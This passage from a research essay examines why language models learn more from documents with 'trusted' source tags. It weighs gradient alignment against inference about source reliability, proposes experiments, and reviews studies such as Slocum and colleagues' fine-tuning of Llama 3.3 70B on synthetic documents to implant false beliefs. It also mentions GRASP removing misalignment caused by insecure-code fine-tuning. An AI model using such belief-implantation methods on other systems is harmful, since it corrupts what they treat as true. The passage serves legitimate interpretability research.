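For the tag experiment, the groups should be random blocks of Stage 1 texts, like ordinary batches. If SGD's implicit penalty causes the tag effect, the gap should be small without the penalty and grow with $\beta$. If it doesn't, the gap should return as soon as full-batch training works well, and the penalty should add little. Researchers would also need to measure cosine similarity, because the penalty can reduce gradient variance by shortening gradients without aligning them.

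A penalty that directly increases the inner products between the gradients of trusted-tag definitions and those of their questions would be much less informative. Increasing these inner products almost necessarily makes updates on the definitions improve the answers, so the gap would grow under either account. Zhang and colleagues' training method has the same limitation as a test because it rewards useful updates directly, although it would be a good way to produce a stronger effect.

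A useful control is to add the penalty to small-batch training too. In Geiping and colleagues' image experiment, this raised accuracy only from 95.70% to 95.81%, while the same kind of penalty helped full-batch training. A similar pattern in the tag gap would suggest that the penalty substitutes for an effect that small-batch training already has.

The computing time required may be one reason nobody seems to have run this test. A single run of the two-stage experiment took Krasheninnikov and colleagues about six GPU-hours, presumably spent almost entirely on the 20 passes over Stage 1. The 3,000 passes that Geiping and colleagues used would take about 900 GPU-hours, and evaluating the gradients twice would roughly double that. Eleven such runs would take about 20,000 GPU-hours, as much as the whole original project.

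The image version of the tag experiment takes less compute, about two hours per run on a consumer graphics card, so it is a good place to start. It draws new digit images for every batch and therefore has no fixed full batch, but Geiping and colleagues solved a similar problem by making ten altered copies of every training image in advance and training on that fixed set. Full-batch training reached 88.44% accuracy with longer training alone and 95.11% with clipping and the penalty, close to SGD's 95.20%.

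### Removing the tag's direction

If the model represents a source's reliability in its activations, researchers could remove that representation while the model learns the Stage 2 definitions. They would find the difference between the average activations after the two tags, then subtract each activation's component along that direction. They would leave the activations intact for the test questions.

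This experiment could easily mislead if it used only two tags. A tag can influence the rest of its definition only through the activations, so removing all trace of it would shrink the gap under any account. The latent-source account specifically requires different tags to share one representation of reliability, so Stage 1 should use several trusted and several distrusted tags. Researchers could find the direction using some of the tags and remove it from definitions with the others. If the gap disappears, the model probably uses a shared representation of reliability. If it remains, each tag may have its own effect on the gradients, or the representation may be too complicated for one direction to capture.

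The result would be stronger if adding the trusted direction to definitions with a distrusted tag made the model absorb more from them. Removing a random direction of the same size would show whether the intervention merely disrupts learning.

A related tool acts on the updates and leaves the activations alone. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, introduce GRASP, which first fine-tunes a model in the ordinary way and looks for a dominant pattern in the change to each weight matrix. The pattern consists of an output direction $u$ and an input direction $v$. GRASP then discards the fine-tuned weights and trains again, removing that pattern from every gradient $G$:

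$$G \leftarrow G - (u^{\top} G v)\, u v^{\top}.$$

The model can still use what it already represents along those directions, but training cannot strengthen its reliance on them. In a 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on insecure code, GRASP removed all the measured misalignment on unrelated questions and kept 98% of the performance on the coding task. It also cut misalignment from bad medical advice to about a fifth in a smaller model, and more than halved a political drift caused by financial advice from Reddit.

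Gilligan-Lee and colleagues did not test source tags, and their automatic method for finding the direction may not work for them. It assumes that one unwanted pattern pushes in the same direction in every example and dominates the rest of the update, which may not hold for two tags with opposite meanings. Because the tags are known, however, researchers could find the direction from labelled examples and keep only the projection step.

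A gap that remained after the projection would not rule out latent-source inference, because inoculation prompts still worked after Grant and colleagues removed a similar component from the gradient.

### Reversing the tags midway

The two small models disagree most clearly about definitions the model has already learned. Suppose training continues after Stage 2 with new aliases and questions, but the formerly distrusted tag now marks correct definitions and the formerly trusted tag marks incorrect ones. Both accounts predict that, once the model has adapted, it will absorb more from new definitions with the newly reliable tag.

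The two models make different predictions about the *old* Stage 2 definitions. In the read-time model, the retrieval weights change from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.9, so the answer for bgn falls from 0.45 to 0.05 and the answer for qwe rises from 0.05 to 0.45, although the model has not trained on either definition again. In the write-time model, a new value of $c_t$ affects only future updates, so the answers stay at 0.45 and 0.05.

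Real models also forget, so researchers would need a control that trains for equally long without reversing the tags. They should not repeat old definitions, because training again on an old dataset could change the answers for reasons unrelated to trust. *Fresh in memory* reports that this moves the dataset's aliases to the "most recent" end of the model's internal ordering. Both tags should also appear equally often at every point in training.

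The speed at which the model reverses its treatment of new definitions would be harder to interpret. After 1,000 consistent definitions and 250 contradictions, a Bayesian reasoner who assumes a fixed reliability still expects the formerly trusted tag to be right 80% of the time. That estimate falls to 50% only after 1,000 contradictions. A reasoner who allows for sources that change would switch sooner, but gradient descent may also switch sooner because new updates overwrite old ones.

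### Separating definitions from questions in Stage 1

The small models also predict that the order of training within Stage 1 matters, which an experiment could test. If the write-time model memorizes all the definitions before it is trained on any questions, no error remains for the store to reduce, and $c_t$ stays at zero. If the questions come first, the store already contains the answers when training on the definitions begins, so $c_t$ can grow.

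The read-time model makes the opposite prediction, that definitions have to come first so that the stores are full when the questions begin to adjust the retrieval weights. If the questions come first, the model memorizes the answers while the stores are empty, and the retrieval weights stay at zero.

If the tag effect instead requires definitions and questions to alternate in successive small batches, it should be weak whichever block comes first. A real network may use both mechanisms and will forget some of the first block while it trains on the second, so the size of the effect in each order would matter more than whether it appears.

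In a 2024 post, Krasheninnikov asks whether the effect also occurs in random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees and do not learn by following gradients. If it does, something other than gradient alignment can produce it. But a forest normally fits all its data at once, so only the single-stage version would apply, and the result might reveal little about language models.

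### The tests together

The abstract of *Implicit capabilities of language models*, Krasheninnikov's 2025 thesis, restates the effect and mentions no new test of its mechanism. Other researchers do not appear to have published the missing source-tag experiments either. In the table, "alignment from noise" means that SGD's implicit penalty causes the effect.

| Test | Alignment from noise predicts | Latent-source inference predicts | Do they disagree? | Result for source tags |
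|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity before Stage 2 | Higher for the trusted tag | Higher for the trusted tag | No | Higher by inner product and cosine |
| Tags 50% reliable | No gap | No gap | No | No gap |
| Tags 95% reliable, answers contradict the tag | The tag may outweigh the answers | The answers win in a full Bayesian model; the tag may win in a simpler one | Only with the full Bayesian model | The tag can win |
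| Never-seen tag | No fixed rank | Between the other two in the simple Bayesian model | Partly | Above the trusted tag in two stages, below it in joint training |
| Larger batches at equal training loss | The gap shrinks | The gap stays about the same | Yes | None known |
| Full batches with a general alignment penalty | The gap grows with the penalty | The penalty adds little | Yes | None known |
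| Removing a direction that several tags share | The gap may survive | The gap shrinks | Partly | None known |
| Reversed tags, new definitions | The gap reverses | The gap reverses | No | None known |
| Reversed tags, old definitions | Little change beyond forgetting | The gap reverses at read-time, stays at write-time | Only with the read-time version | None known |
| Definitions and questions in separate blocks | A weak effect in either order | Definitions must come first at read-time, questions at write-time | Yes | None known |

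## Whether large models trained on realistic documents behave this way

A model has no evidence about whether a random tag marks reliable text until Stage 1. It already has such evidence for the name of a well-known university or newspaper, which appears many times in pretraining. Real marks of credibility could therefore change what a model absorbs without any Stage 1. On the latent-source account, this would happen because the model has learned which kinds of source are usually right. The gradient-alignment account would predict the same effect if learning from texts with that mark had previously helped the model predict other texts.

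Accurate text is usually useful for predicting other text, but not always. A register of serial numbers may agree with every other text that mentions its entries, yet such mentions are so rare that storing the entries hardly lowers the loss. A model that tracks reliability should readily absorb a new entry, while a model whose gradients have come to favour useful text should not. It therefore matters whether the marker in an experiment tracked truth (in the sense of agreement with the rest of the data), frequency or style.

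### Famous institutions, invented ones and none

The closest test with a large model and realistic documents is in *Believe It or Not*. Stewart Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to treat false claims as true, such as the claim that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F. For each claim, they had a language model write 40,000 documents as if it were true, including academic papers, news articles and textbooks. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web documents.

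To test the effect of credibility, the researchers had the language model Claude revise the finished documents. One version attributed the content to well-known people and institutions, another to believable invented ones, and a third removed all affiliations. None of these changes affected how far the model adopted the false fact. A fourth version replaced technical language with lay terms, which lowered the model's belief in the false fact on some tests. The drop was clearest on a test that shows the model highly technical text, so it may partly reflect unfamiliar vocabulary. The rewriting also tended to make the documents more generic.

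The researchers started from a rough set of documents with contradictions, vague statements and placeholders such as "[Name Here]", and had Claude improve different features. Belief rose substantially when the documents matched the description of the false world more closely and when they stated its content more directly. Making them more realistic had much less effect.

The lack of an effect from famous names is only weak evidence against either account, mainly because all the documents agreed. Suppose a Bayesian reader thinks that a source is right about a yes-or-no claim only 51% of the time, and that documents err independently. Each document multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by 51/49, or about 1.04. After 500 documents, a claim that started at a million to one against ends at almost 500 to 1 in favour. After 40,000 documents, a reader with even slight trust in the sources would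 be nearly certain, so greater trust could add almost nothing.

Gradient alignment could also leave no visible difference. Suppose each document closes 1/2,000 of the remaining gap to full belief if it cites a famous institution and 1/4,000 if it cites an unknown one. After 2,000 documents, belief would be 63% with the famous institution and 39% with the unknown one. After 40,000, it would be above 99.99% in both cases.

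Slocum and colleagues found signs of such a ceiling. Belief typically emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and by 10,000 it was already high on some tests for the more plausible facts. It kept rising for the least plausible facts and on harder tests, so a difference between sources could have appeared there. The comparison would be more sensitive with about 2,000 documents.

The fine-tuning data also didn't show any institution making errors, and each version of the documents used only one kind of attribution, unlike the data in the tag experiment. All the synthetic documents opened with the same marker string, which may have led the model to group them more strongly than the names did. A document formatted as an academic paper looks like the work of a careful source even without affiliations.

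### Formal text and conflicting biographies

A preference between sources is more likely to show when documents conflict. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on biographies of 1,000 invented people. Each person had two conflicting sets of facts about birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer. Five biographies in one style gave one set, and five in another style gave the other. The researchers then measured how often the model assigned a higher probability to a short statement of the first style's version of a fact than to one of the second's.

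| Styles in conflict | First style preferred |
|---|---|
| Newspaper against novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report against novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper against social media | 60.7% |
| Scientific report against social media | 59.1% |
| Correct against poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Newspaper against scientific report | 50.3% |
| Social media against novel | 50.2% |

The preference for the newspaper version over the novel version held in 64.8% of cases even when the test statements were written in the style of a novel, so it does not come from a similarity in style between the training and test texts. Among Pythia models, the preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size. Llama 2 also learned newspaper and scientific texts faster when nothing contradicted them.

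The marker in this experiment was style. The fine-tuning data supported both versions equally, so the preference must come from pretraining or from some property of the styles. Formal prose might be easier to learn from, which would explain the preference without any notion of trust.

A further experiment counts against that explanation. Li and colleagues added neutrally styled biographies of some people, each agreeing with either the newspaper or the novel version, and then tested the model on people without such biographies. When the two versions had received equal support, the preference for newspapers disappeared. When nine out of ten of the added biographies agreed with the novels, it reversed. If formal prose were merely easier to learn from, how often each style had been supported should not have mattered so much.

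### Names that acquire a record

Li and colleagues obtained a similar result with invented newspaper names, which the model had no prior information about. Each biography opened with "According to" and a name from one of two sets. The model had almost no preference when both sets had equal support, and its preference for the better-supported set grew with the imbalance. At a ratio of nine to one, the preference took about ten epochs to level off.

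The model also learned to prefer the source with more support when the marker was less obvious. In this version, every biography cited the same newspaper, and only the volume number differed, below 1,000 for one source and above it for the other. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the model can use relations between numbers, although counting digits would have been enough. Either way, the model had to represent many different numbers as one group, as the latent-source account requires.

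Li and colleagues propose that models detect features that signal agreement with other data and use them to determine whether to learn a text. This is close to the latent-source account applied during training, but their results also fit gradient alignment. A biography helps predict the neutral biographies that agree with it, so gradients on texts from the better-supported source should align better with those on other texts. The results also do not establish that the trust signal acts during learning. All the data were in a single fine-tuning run, and the model may have stored both versions and favoured one when tested.

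The closest experiment with named sources and a very large model has the same limitation. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on descriptions of 60 invented chatbots. The descriptions were attributed to two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, which disagreed about every chatbot. For 40 of the chatbots, the data also contained unsourced descriptions that agreed with one outlet. They then tested the model on what the other 20 chatbots did.

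| Share of unattributed descriptions that agreed with TechNews | Answers that agreed with TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

The marker here was correlated with truth. At 75% reliability, the model's answers matched TechNews far more than 75% of the time, which is consistent with choosing the likelier answer when only one can be given. The 60% in the last row may be noise, or GPT-3 may have already associated the name TechNews with greater knowledge of chatbots.

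The effect is much larger than in the tag experiment, but the task was easier. The model only had to recall one of two competing descriptions, so a slight preference for one could determine its answer. When Berglund and colleagues tried to make the model act on the reliable source's descriptions, the early results were inconclusive.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets both this result and the tag effect as inference about sources, where a source's reliability is a hypothesis that explains why its statements fit the rest of the training data. This is a version of the latent-source account, but the paper does not test it against gradient alignment.

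### A marker for documents worth storing

A marker can also help a model when no document is false. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of invented people and estimated how many bits of fact the models stored per parameter. One eighth of the training text came from "useful" biographies, whose facts each appeared 100 times. The rest was "junk" about people from a pool of 100 million, too large for any one person to appear often.

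The junk cut the models' capacity for useful facts by a factor of up to 20. When every useful biography opened with the same special token, capacity fell by only a factor of two. When each fact also appeared 300 times instead of 100, the models did as well as models trained on 100 appearances without junk.

This marker tracked how often facts recurred. The junk facts were as true as the useful ones, but storing them was a waste because they rarely came up again. Junk that repeated facts about only 1,000 people many times did no harm, even without a marker. The remedy also worked when the special token marked the junk instead of the useful biographies, so the models only needed the token to tell the two kinds of text apart, whether or not it indicated quality.

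The result fits an account based on usefulness better than one based on truth. A latent-source account could explain it if the hidden variable were whether a source's facts will recur, but that variable would not be trust in the ordinary sense. The result is also not direct evidence for gradient alignment, since storing the repeated facts directly lowered the models' training loss.

Allen-Zhu and Li also did not include an equivalent of Stage 2. Researchers could add one by continuing training on biographies of new people, attaching the token to half of them and repeating all of them equally often. If the models still stored more about the people with the token, this would be the tag effect, except that the token had been associated with frequency instead of truth.

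### Source labels in pretraining

Web addresses are a natural marker of this kind, and developers have begun to use them. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each document's website domain name before its text for the first 90% of pretraining and left it out for the last 10%. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens matched the average score of an ordinary model trained on 240 billion.

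Gao and colleagues tested scrambled addresses and topic labels, and concluded that the labels mainly group documents by source. The reputation of the websites therefore does not seem to be the main cause. A model could still learn a form of trust, because a scrambled address is much like a random tag, and the model can learn how accurate the documents that carry it are. But documents from one website share subjects, vocabulary and style as well as a level of accuracy, and the experiment does not separate the effects of these.

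Quality labels are closer to the trusted and distrusted tags, and the evidence that they help is mixed. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that full web addresses cut the training needed to reach a given performance from 100 billion tokens to 60 billion, while scores for educational quality made no noticeable difference. The finer-grained scores that Fan and colleagues used did help, but combining them with addresses gave no lasting gain. A coarse label before the document, the nearest equivalent of a two-way tag, again had no effect. A rough label may add little information because a model can judge how educational a document is from its text, whereas in the tag experiment only the tag indicates whether to believe a new definition.

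All these studies measured general performance, not whether models absorbed more from good sources than from bad ones, so they do little to support either account of the tag effect.

In one test, Gao and colleagues put different web addresses before commonsense questions and left the model's parameters unchanged. The model answered 60.9% correctly with the address of the trivia site Fact Monster, 53.6% with that of a 4chan board, and 54.7% with no address. Real source names can therefore affect how a model uses what it has stored when it reads a prompt. But the address was in the prompt, whereas the questions about bgn and qwe contain no tag.

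Labels can make unlabelled text harder for a model to handle. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* reports that a model trained only on text with web addresses performs worse without them, so its method drops the addresses at the end of training. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) traces a similar problem in artificial languages to a weaker ability to infer hidden features of a text from a short prompt. A model pretrained with clear labels might therefore learn less about inferring the source of a text for itself.

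### Trust in the prompt and trust in training

If one trust variable governs both reading and learning, models should show the same preferences in both. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models numerical questions, told them that a news outlet had given a different answer, and measured how much they changed their answers. The outlet's reliability had almost no effect. Its popularity mattered about twice as much, though still little, and newer and larger models were no better at distinguishing reliable outlets. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found a clear preference for sources with a credible reputation, but the models needed fine-tuning before they could ignore repetition. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) found that models gave more weight to a source that described plausible methods, and that adding impossible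 statistics increased its influence about 74% as much as adding valid ones. These preferences resemble those in training, where repetition and formal style mattered and famous institutions made little difference. But the studies used different models and tasks, and repetition can strengthen learning without any judgement about a source, so the resemblance is only weak evidence for a shared variable.

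Researchers could test more directly for a link between how a model reads sources and how it learns from them by using the same model for both tasks. They would rank outlets by how far each one moves the model's answers in a prompt, then fine-tune the model on new claims from those outlets and ask about the claims without naming a source. Pradhan and Goley also found a direction in the activations of two 32-billion-parameter models that represents methodological style across subjects. If removing this direction during fine-tuning also removed the preference for formal text, that would be evidence that the same representation affects reading and learning.

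As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the two-stage tag experiment on natural documents. Suitable models exist, such as the large open model described in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), whose pretraining texts began with labels for their type, language, subject and source. A replication would need sources with different records of accuracy, new claims in a uniform style, and few enough repetitions to avoid a ceiling effect. To distinguish the two explanations, it should also include a source that is always accurate but whose statements seldom help to predict anything else. If the model absorbed that source's new claims as readily as those of an equally accurate source that is more useful for prediction, this would favour inference about reliability over gradient alignment.
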